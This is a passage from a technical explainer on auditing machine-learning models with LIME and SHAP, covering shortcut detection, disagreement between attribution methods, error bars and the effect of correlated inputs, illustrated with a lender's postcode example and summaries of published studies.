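An auditor who suspects that a model relies on postcode only has to check the score for postcode, but an auditor searching for any hidden shortcut has to check every score and decide which ones seem wrong. Checking more inputs also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a harmless input 5% of the time and its errors are independent, checking 50 harmless inputs carries a 92% risk of at least one false alarm.

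Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared the two tasks. They tested four gradient-based methods but not LIME or SHAP, so their results apply to LIME and SHAP only by analogy. Their networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In each case they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

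To measure each network's reliance, they then added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They classed a network as faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time. A sound network's prediction switched less than 10% of the time for all three shortcuts.

When the experimenters knew about the tag, they could look at the maps for tagged images and see whether the tag stood out. To measure false alarms, they did the same with sound networks. The table gives the similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag:

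| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for faulty networks are less impressive when compared with those for sound ones. For dogs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the tag-only map more closely when the network hardly reacted to the tag than when it relied on it. This may be partly because the measure also counts two maps as similar where both are blank. Still, someone who saw only the faulty network's map would have little basis for concluding that the network relied on the tag.

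Blur was harder to find, even for experimenters who knew about it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.13 and 0.21. A blurred background has no outline to notice. The closest equivalent in a table might be a pattern spread over many columns, such as one hospital rounding its measurements.

To imitate someone who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues used only images without it. They compared the faulty network's maps with a sound network's maps of the same images, reasoning that if the two looked alike, nothing would alert the user. For the tag in hand X-rays, guided backpropagation's maps had a similarity of 0.75, which they consider roughly the threshold for high similarity. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which they consider weak similarity.

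They conclude that all the methods fail at this task, but the low figures don't support this very well, because low figures mean that the maps did change. A better argument is that an auditor usually has only one model and, without a sound model to compare it with, can't tell that its maps have changed. A changed map also wouldn't show a tag that isn't in the picture.

Their study with 200 participants is more direct evidence. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts, then asked participants how likely they were to recommend a model, again from 1 to 5. The median for faulty models was 4 in both groups without explanations and 3 in both with SmoothGrad's maps. Participants who saw the maps were more doubtful but did not reject the faulty models, even when they knew what to look for. Only informed participants who used TCAV, a method that tests a concept supplied by the user,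 had a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown shortcuts. The disagreement is mostly about finding shortcuts the tester doesn't already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues think attribution scores can help when the tester suspects a specific, visible shortcut, provided that the tester uses cases that contain the shortcut and explains the output it pushes the model toward.

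For the lender, this means examining applicants who get the postcode bonus. An auditor who drew only applicants without a steady income would see SHAP scores of 0.03 for postcode instead of 0.08. Even well-chosen cases can't by themselves rule out reliance on an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that a score of zero does not in general mean that the output is insensitive to the input.

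### How one team confirmed a shortcut in COVID-19 X-rays

Outside the laboratory, nobody plants the shortcut, so researchers need another way to confirm what the scores suggest. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

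They copied the approach of several earlier papers. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals, which already suggested that something was wrong.

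To find out what the model relied on, they used Expected Gradients, a method that, like SHAP, compares each image with a set of reference images. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the laterality markers (labels that show which side of the body is left or right).

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they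 tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds far more than nearly all random patches did.

The maps were useful for choosing which parts of the image to edit. The edits proved that the network responded to those parts, and the random patches showed that it wasn't responding to just any disturbance. Testing in another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut, because the difference in patient positioning also existed in the Spanish data.

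### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests give experimenters more control over what the model does. For their main tests on tables in *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small neural networks by hand instead of training them. They design each network to follow a known rule, pair it with artificial data, and compare the scores from LIME, Kernel SHAP and other methods with the scores the rule calls for. Because each network follows its rule exactly, a bad score points to a fault in the method, whereas with a trained model the fault could be in the model or the method.

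Each network isolates one kind of behavior. In one, a yes-or-no input cancels the effect of a numeric input. In another, a yes-or-no input changes the weight of a numeric input, as steady income changes the weight of postcode from 0 to 0.2 in the lender's model. For interactions like this, someone has to decide how to divide the credit between the inputs, so a method can do badly only because it divides it differently from the test.

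A third network includes inputs that raise the raw scores of all classes equally. These inputs don't affect the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and adding 5 to both scores leaves those probabilities unchanged. An auditor who explained one raw score instead of the probability would wrongly conclude that these inputs affect the prediction. Lee and colleagues also used their tests to identify an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

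Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, wanted planted shortcuts that were less extreme than usual and whose effect they could measure. They inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With names planted in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, they measured this accuracy:

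| Review | With the original name | With the misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

When they raised the proportion to 1%, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. A rarer name that pointed to the right answer only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. With such graded shortcuts, researchers can test how strong a model's reliance must be before a method detects it, which they can't do with a shortcut that is always right. Eshuijs and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Bastings and colleagues, in which each attribution method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the method's settings.

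In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores with the effects of changes made inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Separately, they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its output between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

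Across 116 features, the size of a feature's average SHAP score over many sentences had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the size of its effect for a linear probe, and 0.28 for a probe with a small neural network. The correlations for the direction of the effect were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. In a separate test limited to features active in a given sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the effect (0.14 and 0.09), while the average scores correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44).

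Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences by adding an emotional clause to neutral sentences, and another 100 by deleting the only emotional word from other sentences. They then tested whether SHAP could identify the features whose activity had changed. It ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an insertion but only 52% after a deletion, where guessing would give 50%. Deletions were thus harder to detect than insertions, just as a missing watermark was harder to detect than a present one. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

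The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. It also applies SHAP to a probe but measures effects in GPT-2. SHAP's scores were exact for the linear probe, so a poor match with GPT-2's behavior may mean only that the probe uses the features differently from GPT-2. The same mismatch can arise when an auditor trains a set of trees to imitate a black-box model and then runs SHAP on the trees.

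## What if LIME and SHAP disagree, or a second run changes the scores?

An auditor who runs both LIME and SHAP may find that one ranks postcode near the top and the other ranks it at the bottom. Running the same method twice can also change the ranking. The disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is right, but its cause determines whether more computing will help.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a lender's larger model has five inputs, and the two methods give these made-up scores for one applicant:

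| Input | SHAP score | SHAP rank | LIME score | LIME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Postcode | 0.12 | 2 | −0.01 | 5 |
| Debt | −0.10 | 3 | −0.09 | 2 |
| Payment history | 0.08 | 4 | 0.07 | 3 |
| Loan size | −0.05 | 5 | −0.04 | 4 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define six measures of agreement, based on what data scientists told them they look for. Four of the measures compare the top k inputs, ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign. The simplest is

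feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k

Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both.

| Measure | Top 3 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.20 |

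Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals n, the number of inputs. Two random orderings of the inputs share k/n of their top k on average, so a high value is weak evidence that two rankings are similar when k is close to n.

The other two measures compare the order of any inputs the auditor chooses. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an input's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Here the differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so ρ is 0.4. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, which is 7 out of 10.

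All three mismatched pairs involve postcode. Without postcode, ρ rises to 1, and if the auditor compares only postcode, debt and payment history, it falls to −0.5. An overall measure can therefore be fairly high even when the methods disagree sharply about the one input under suspicion. The auditor should report that input's own rank, sign and score under each method.

### How often the methods disagree

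Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between them.

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network that predicts COMPAS risk groups from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit records, which have 20 inputs. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

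Images were an exception, at least for LIME and SHAP. When both methods scored the same patches of an image, their feature agreement was 0.95 and their rank correlation was 0.90.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found mixed results when it compared the two methods' overall rankings of inputs for a credit-risk model. Eight inputs were in both top tens, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The order of the inputs had a Kendall correlation of 0.43, meaning that the methods put about 71% of pairs in the same order. This was not clearly different from chance (p = 0.18).

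*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared the methods' word lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. LIME and SHAP averaged 0.31, which means they shared a little under half of their words if the lists were equally long. This was still the highest average for any pair of methods in the paper.

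### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which explanation they would rely on. Where explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time. In about a third of their reasons, they cited a method's theory or publication date. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23%, that LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data.

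None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky in an audit, because an auditor who expects bias may prefer the list that puts postcode second, and the model's developer may prefer the other list.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses either used arbitrary rules of thumb or showed no idea how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model.

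### Why the scores differ

Sometimes LIME and SHAP disagree because they measure different things. For the original three-input loan model, LIME with a narrow kernel gives the (1,1,1) applicant's postcode a score of 0.2, while SHAP with a no-advantages reference gives 0.1. Both calculations are exact, so more samples would not remove the difference. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods have things like the reference and the way of altering cases in common. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way.

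The auditor should also check that both methods explain the same saved model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes cases where two methods disagree about one model from cases where one method explains equally good models differently. In the second case, the models may really rely on different inputs.

Settings can also change the scores of a single method. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on the Adult census data and then, without retraining it, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range. Patel tried six sets of ranges and explained predictions for the same 120 people each time. For comparison, Patel also reran the method on unaltered data and measured how much the age score changed.

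When the model received different ages, SHAP's age score typically moved 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did on a rerun, although at most 5.8% of predicted classes changed. LIME's age score moved more than it did on a rerun for only two of the six sets. The top three inputs hardly changed under either method. Patel points out that SHAP was not necessarily wrong, because the model's input had changed.

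The remaining cause is sampling noise, and estimates of its size vary widely. In Patel's reruns, the median rank correlation was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports much less stable rankings for a neural network that predicts serious late payment from ten inputs. Each run explained the same cases with a new random sample of 100 reference cases, and the top input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. The runs used all 1,024 combinations of present and absent inputs, so the changes probably came from the reference cases. Patel's reruns appear to have kept the same 40 reference cases, which may partly explain why their SHAP rankings were more stable.

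The neural network's results also depended on the data. On German credit and diabetes records, the input that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. Rankings could change between runs even when the prediction was confident (close to 0 or 1), because several inputs can still have nearly equal scores.

Using more samples reduces only sampling noise, which usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Krishna and colleagues had already increased their sample sizes until the scores stopped changing much, or had used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

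### Agreement is weak evidence

For the (1,1,1) applicant, LIME with equal weights and SHAP with the no-advantages reference both give postcode a score of 0.1. Both scores are half the effect of changing the postcode, because both methods spread the joint effect of income and postcode in the same way, so their agreement doesn't confirm that 0.1 is the full effect.

A method can also be consistent because it is insensitive. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across many models that performed about equally well. LIME tended to rank the same input first for all of them, while SHAP's top input varied more. LIME got a perfect score on a test of cases where the top inputs differ, but it produced almost no such cases, and the paper does not count the score as validation.

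Agreement between runs has the same weakness. Summarizing the reference data with k-means makes SHAP's scores vary much less between runs, but it also changes what they measure. For a decision tree trained on the late-payment data, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* counted how often the top three inputs differed from the full-data result by more than a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. They did so in 89% of comparisons with k-means, against 6% with randomly chosen reference cases.

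*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. If a lender trained its model for agreement, agreement between the methods would partly reflect the training objective, and the model might still rely on postcode.

### Putting error bars on the scores

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give each score a 95% credible interval. This range should have a 95% probability of containing the score the method would give with unlimited samples. They computed intervals from 100 altered cases and checked whether these contained the scores computed from 10,000. LIME's intervals contained those scores 95.5% of the time on COMPAS data and 96.9% on German credit data. SHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing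 them 87.9% and 89.6% of the time, respectively.

They also derived an estimate of how many altered cases a test needs:

N ≈ 4·s² / [ π̄ · (W / 1.96)² ]

Here s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear formula, π̄ is the average weight of an altered case, and W is the margin on either side of the score. (The paper calls W the width of the interval, but its derivation fits half the width.) A tester can run a small first batch of altered cases to estimate s² and π̄, then work out how many more to add.

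For the loan model with equal weights, LIME's formula is off by 0.05 in every case, so s² is 0.0025, and π̄ is 1. A margin of 0.01 requires about 384 altered cases, and a margin of 0.001 requires about 38,400. The larger sample would put postcode's score between roughly 0.099 and 0.101, still only half of what postcode adds to the model's output for the (1,1,1) applicant. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, the uncertainty in the scores falls to zero as the number of samples grows, but the linear formula's error remains, so they report that error separately.

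An aggregate score also needs an error bar, because the auditor has scored only some of the applicants. In the lender's population, postcode's absolute SHAP score is 0.08 for 60% of people and 0.03 for the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.0245. With 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and exact scores, the 95% interval around the mean of 0.06 runs from about 0.0585 to 0.0615. The whole interval is far above the limit of 0.02, although it doesn't include the error from sampling the reference data.

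When scores are estimated, an input that the model ignores can get a positive mean absolute score, because taking absolute values makes noise in both directions positive. If each of the input's scores has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the mean will be about 0.024, which exceeds the same limit. Explaining more applicants makes this mean more precise but doesn't remove the error, so the auditor has to reduce the noise by using more samples for each applicant.

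### Testing whether a ranking is stable

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether an input's rank would hold up with unlimited samples. When the next input down is the closest competitor, the test requires

(higher score − lower score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) > 1.96

for a 5% error rate, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and the scores are absolute values. The procedure starts with the top input, moves down the list, and stops at the first rank it can't confirm.

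Suppose every SHAP score in the five-input example has a standard error of 0.01. Income leads postcode by 0.18, which gives 12.7, so its first place is secure. Postcode leads debt by only 0.02, which gives 1.41, so its second place is not. For methods that estimate each score as a separate average, the number of samples needed per input is about

n = (1.96 / gap)² · (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples. If each standard error of 0.01 came from 100 samples, s₁ and s₂ are both 0.1, and the auditor needs about 192 samples for each of the two inputs.

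If the auditor keeps adding samples and retesting until the gap passes, the chance of a false result rises. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest either discarding the samples for the two tied inputs and drawing a larger new set, or using a stricter test that remains valid however often the auditor checks.

In their experiments, each covering 30 cases with 50 runs per case, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but many rankings failed the test. For a neural network trained on German credit data, they could not confirm even the top input for more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% level.

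An unstable rank may not matter if the standard is a limit on the score itself. In the example, postcode might really rank third, but its score is 0.12, give or take about 0.02, which is well above the lender's limit of 0.05 for any one applicant.

### Some groups get less accurate explanations

Error bars also don't show whether LIME describes the model equally well for all groups. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured fidelity as how often LIME's formula and the model gave the same classification. With two groups, the paper's mean fidelity gap is the difference between the groups' fidelity rates.

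They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and varied how differently an input predicted the outcome in each. When the difference was large, the fidelity gap was 27.6 percentage points for a neural network that did not receive group membership, 5.9 points for one that did, and below 1 point for logistic regression. The first gap was likely so large because the other two inputs together nearly revealed a person's group, so the network could learn a separate pattern for each group that LIME's linear formula could not match. Leaving out a protected attribute, a common precaution, can therefore widen the fidelity gap between groups.

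Other problems mattered less. Unrepresentative training data for one group produced gaps of up to 4.5 points, while small samples and missing inputs produced gaps of at most 1.6.

The gaps were also smaller on real data, ranging from 4.6 to 7.8 points on the Adult census data with equal numbers of men and women in training. Including gender made the gap larger on this data, the opposite of the simulation's result, so auditors can't assume that either including or excluding it is safer. They can compute fidelity separately for each group, since this requires only the model's answers and LIME's formula. If fidelity is low for a group, that is a reason to trust postcode's score less there, though it doesn't prove the score is wrong.

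### Extra instability in language models

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out that the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model whose answers don't vary, and they examine which guarantees still hold when the answers do vary. For instance, if the answer to the full prompt changes during the calculation, the scores may add up to a result that the model no longer gives.

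Explanations can be unstable even when a model's answers are fixed. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, applied a version of Kernel SHAP to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of short English sentences. Small changes in input formatting and in the background data changed the scores. The evidence is limited because Kancharla tested only one model, had to reshape the text to make SHAP work, and gives no figures for how much the scores changed.

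An auditor can measure how much the language model's output varies on its own by sending the same prompt many times. If the output varies by 0.05 across these runs, a single 0.05 drop after deleting a word is no evidence that the model relies on that word.

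## What happens when inputs are correlated?

Running the model more often can reduce sampling noise, but it can't fix the problem caused by correlated inputs. To score one input, SHAP has to remove others, and there are two defensible ways to replace the removed values. If income and postcode are correlated, one way can indicate that the model uses postcode while the other indicates that it doesn't, even when both calculations are exact.

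### Two ways to fill the gaps

When SHAP keeps a set S of inputs, v(S) is the model's average output after filling in the rest. The two versions take this average over different cases:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, r), with r drawn from all the reference cases

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, r), with r drawn only from cases that share the values x_S

Here x_S contains the applicant's own values for the kept inputs, and r contains the values that fill in the others. Suppose SHAP keeps an applicant's steady income and fills in the postcode. Interventional SHAP draws the postcode from everyone in the reference data, while conditional SHAP draws it only from people with a steady income.

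Sarpong and Commey treat the two versions as answers to different questions. The interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to its baseline value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the input's value.

### Three models with the same answers

Suppose that in the lender's records, everyone with a steady income lives in the favoured postcode and nobody else does. Half of the applicants have both advantages and half have neither. Payment history is unrelated to either. We can compare the lender's model with two simpler ones, 0.3 + 0.5·I + 0.1·H, which ignores postcode, and 0.3 + 0.5·P + 0.1·H, which ignores income. For applicants with a clean history, they give these outputs:

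| Model | Both advantages | Neither | Income only (never occurs) | Postcode only (never occurs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ignores postcode | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ignores income | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The models agree on every real applicant, including those without a clean history. With the lender's records as the reference data, the (1,1,1) applicant gets these SHAP scores:

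| Model | Interventional: income | Interventional: postcode | Conditional: income | Conditional: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Ignores postcode | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Ignores income | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

We can derive the first row by keeping the clean history throughout, since it adds 0.1 whatever the other inputs are. The lender's model averages 0.65 over the records. If interventional SHAP keeps the steady income and draws the postcode from everyone, the average is 0.8, halfway between 0.9 and 0.7. Income therefore adds 0.15 when it comes first. If postcode comes first, it adds nothing, and income then adds 0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives income 0.20 and leaves 0.05 for postcode.

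Conditional SHAP never uses the 0.7, because everyone with a steady income lives in the favoured postcode. Whichever of the two inputs is added first raises the average prediction from 0.65 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore gets 0.125 in all three models.

LIME behaves like interventional SHAP here because it also varies income and postcode independently when it alters rows. With equal weights, it gives postcode 0.1 in the lender's model, 0 in the model that ignores postcode and 0.5 in the model that ignores income.

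The interventional scores show an auditor which input a model uses, which the conditional scores can't, but only because they include the model's answers for applicants who don't exist. Those answers could start to matter if the lender opened a branch in a town where many people with steady incomes lived outside the favoured postcode. Those with a clean history would score 0.7, 0.9 or 0.4, depending on the model. However, a trained model could only extrapolate to such people, so retraining it on the same records might change postcode's interventional score a lot while every real applicant's score stayed the same.

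### The case for interventional SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP is the right choice because an explanation of a program should describe what happens when someone changes its inputs. Typing a different income into the program doesn't change the postcode in the next field. In the notation of causal inference, they want

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where Y is the program's output and "do" means that someone sets the values instead of merely observing them. For a program's inputs, this equals the interventional average.

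The dummy property of Shapley values doesn't stop conditional SHAP from giving a nonzero score to an input the model ignores. The property gives zero to a player who adds nothing in the game v. In the model that ignores postcode, learning the postcode of someone with a clean history still raises the expected output from 0.65 to 0.9, so postcode is not a dummy in the conditional game. As with SAGE's original definition, a nonzero conditional score doesn't show that the model depends on the input.

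Their experiments add less support than this argument does. They applied both versions of SHAP to linear models and compared the scores with each input's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional SHAP came closer, but this was almost guaranteed because that product is, by definition, the interventional score for a linear model.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran a more practical test with a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP score and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The model is linear in its log-odds, so the interventional ranking is close to the best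 possible order for this task. Still, the task resembles a rejected applicant's question about which entries on the form led to the rejection.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. They objected, according to Sarpong and Commey, that interventional SHAP runs the model on cases outside the data and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs.

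Suppose a model adds 2.0 times an applicant's January income and subtracts 1.9 times their February income, and the two incomes are always equal. For someone whose income is one unit above average, interventional SHAP gives the months scores of +2.0 and −1.9, although together they raise the output by only 0.1. Conditional SHAP gives each month 0.05. The conditional scores better summarize how income affects predictions for real applicants. However, if the February figure were wrong, the output could change a lot, and only the interventional scores would show this sensitivity.

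*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a case that is common in practice, where developers construct one input by multiplying two others. If SHAP keeps the two original inputs and draws the product from other cases, the product is almost always wrong. The model has learned little about such rows, but its outputs for them affect the scores of real cases. In the ring example, the same weakness allowed an input to score zero on every real case even though the output varied with it.

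Conditional SHAP also has an advantage when the aim is to use a model to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP assigned some credit to the dropped genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did.

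Changing the model instead gave a similar benefit. With elastic net, a relative of lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, interventional SHAP also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting elastic net took seconds, while computing the estimates needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle to using conditional SHAP. With d inputs, it requires the distribution of the missing inputs for each of the 2^d sets of kept inputs. Few datasets contain enough matching cases, so the auditor has to build a second model of the data, and errors in that model affect the scores. The path-dependent version of Tree SHAP is much quicker, but Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), citing earlier tests, warn in *groupShapley* that this version's scores may be highly inaccurate.

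The *Problems* paper calls the choice between the two versions a catch-22, and doubts that Shapley values suit this purpose at all. It discusses asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge to put causes before their effects instead of averaging over every order. If steady incomes led people to move to the favoured postcode, income would come first and get the whole 0.25, and postcode would get nothing. This would happen for all three models, including the one that uses postcode and ignores income. The result might reasonably describe how the advantage arises in society, but it would wrongly suggest that this last model doesn't use postcode.

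Chen and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP when an explanation should be "true to the model" and conditional SHAP when it should be "true to the data", so neither version is right in general. For testing a rule that bans the use of a particular column, this favors interventional SHAP, because a conditional score can neither prove a breach nor rule one out. The auditor should also report how often the altered cases contain combinations of values that real applicants don't have. If most of them do, the score mainly reflects how the model extrapolates.

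### Copies of an input dilute its score

Suppose the lender stores both a postcode and a sales district with the same boundaries, and the model uses only the postcode. The population is again the mixed one, in which 60% of people have a steady income, half live in the favoured postcode, and the two are unrelated. Without the district column, postcode scores 0.08 for the (1,1,1) applicant, which exceeds the lender's limit of 0.05. With the district column, conditional SHAP gives 0.037 to each of the two columns, so both are within the limit.

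Adding the copies' scores together doesn't fully restore the original score either. Their total is 0.073, and income's score rises from 0.180 to 0.187, although the model hasn't changed. The *Problems* paper describes a similar case in which a harmless-looking column perfectly matches a sensitive attribute. Two fairness audits of the same function could report different numbers if only one included the harmless-looking column.

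Interventional SHAP would give 0.08 to the column the model uses and 0 to the copy. However, a model trained on both columns might split the postcode bonus equally between them. Each would then have an interventional score of 0.04, again under the limit. The SHAP scores would be accurate, but the test would be wrong to compare half of the postcode effect with a limit meant for all of it.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, proved a general version of this result. Malware detectors often use overlapping measurements of a program file, such as how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look. Compressing or encrypting the program changes many of these measurements at once. If m measurements all reveal the same hidden factor and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each measurement

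score = (output for this case − average output) / m

The measurement that the model uses keeps half of its credit if there is one redundant measurement, and a fifth if there are four.

They also proved that an unused input can get credit when the correlation is weaker. For a model with two inputs that uses only the first, the conditional score of the second is

score = ½ · (average output among cases with the same value of the second input − average output overall)

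The sign of this score depends on the data. For the model that ignores postcode, suppose that half of the applicants have a steady income and half live in the favoured postcode. In a town where 75% of applicants have both or neither, living in the favoured postcode gets a conditional score of +0.0625. In a town where only 25% do, the score is −0.0625. An auditor might conclude that the model rewards the postcode in the first town and penalizes it in the second, even though it ignores postcode in both. Mohseni and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible but didn't measure how often they occur.

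They did test dilution, using two kinds of tree model, LightGBM and XGBoost, on a malware dataset called EMBER-2018. When they paired 20 inputs with exact copies, the originals' total score under LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5% compared with the predicted 50%. With up to 100 copies, the loss stayed mostly between 40% and 50%. XGBoost's losses varied much more, with an average of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some groups of inputs lost more than 80% of their score, and others occasionally gained.

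Mohseni and colleagues attribute these shifts to the explanation method because, they say, the detectors were fixed and equally accurate throughout. But they explain the differences between LightGBM and XGBoost by how each one selects among identical columns when it builds its trees during training. The detectors therefore seem to have learned to use some of the copies, in which case SHAP was right to credit them. The experiment is good evidence that redundant columns can make each column look less important, but weaker evidence that SHAP credits columns a model doesn't use.

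### Wrong about the model, or wrong about the world?

A similar question arises with a June 2026 simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino on the staff blog Bank Underground. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of inputs plus noise.

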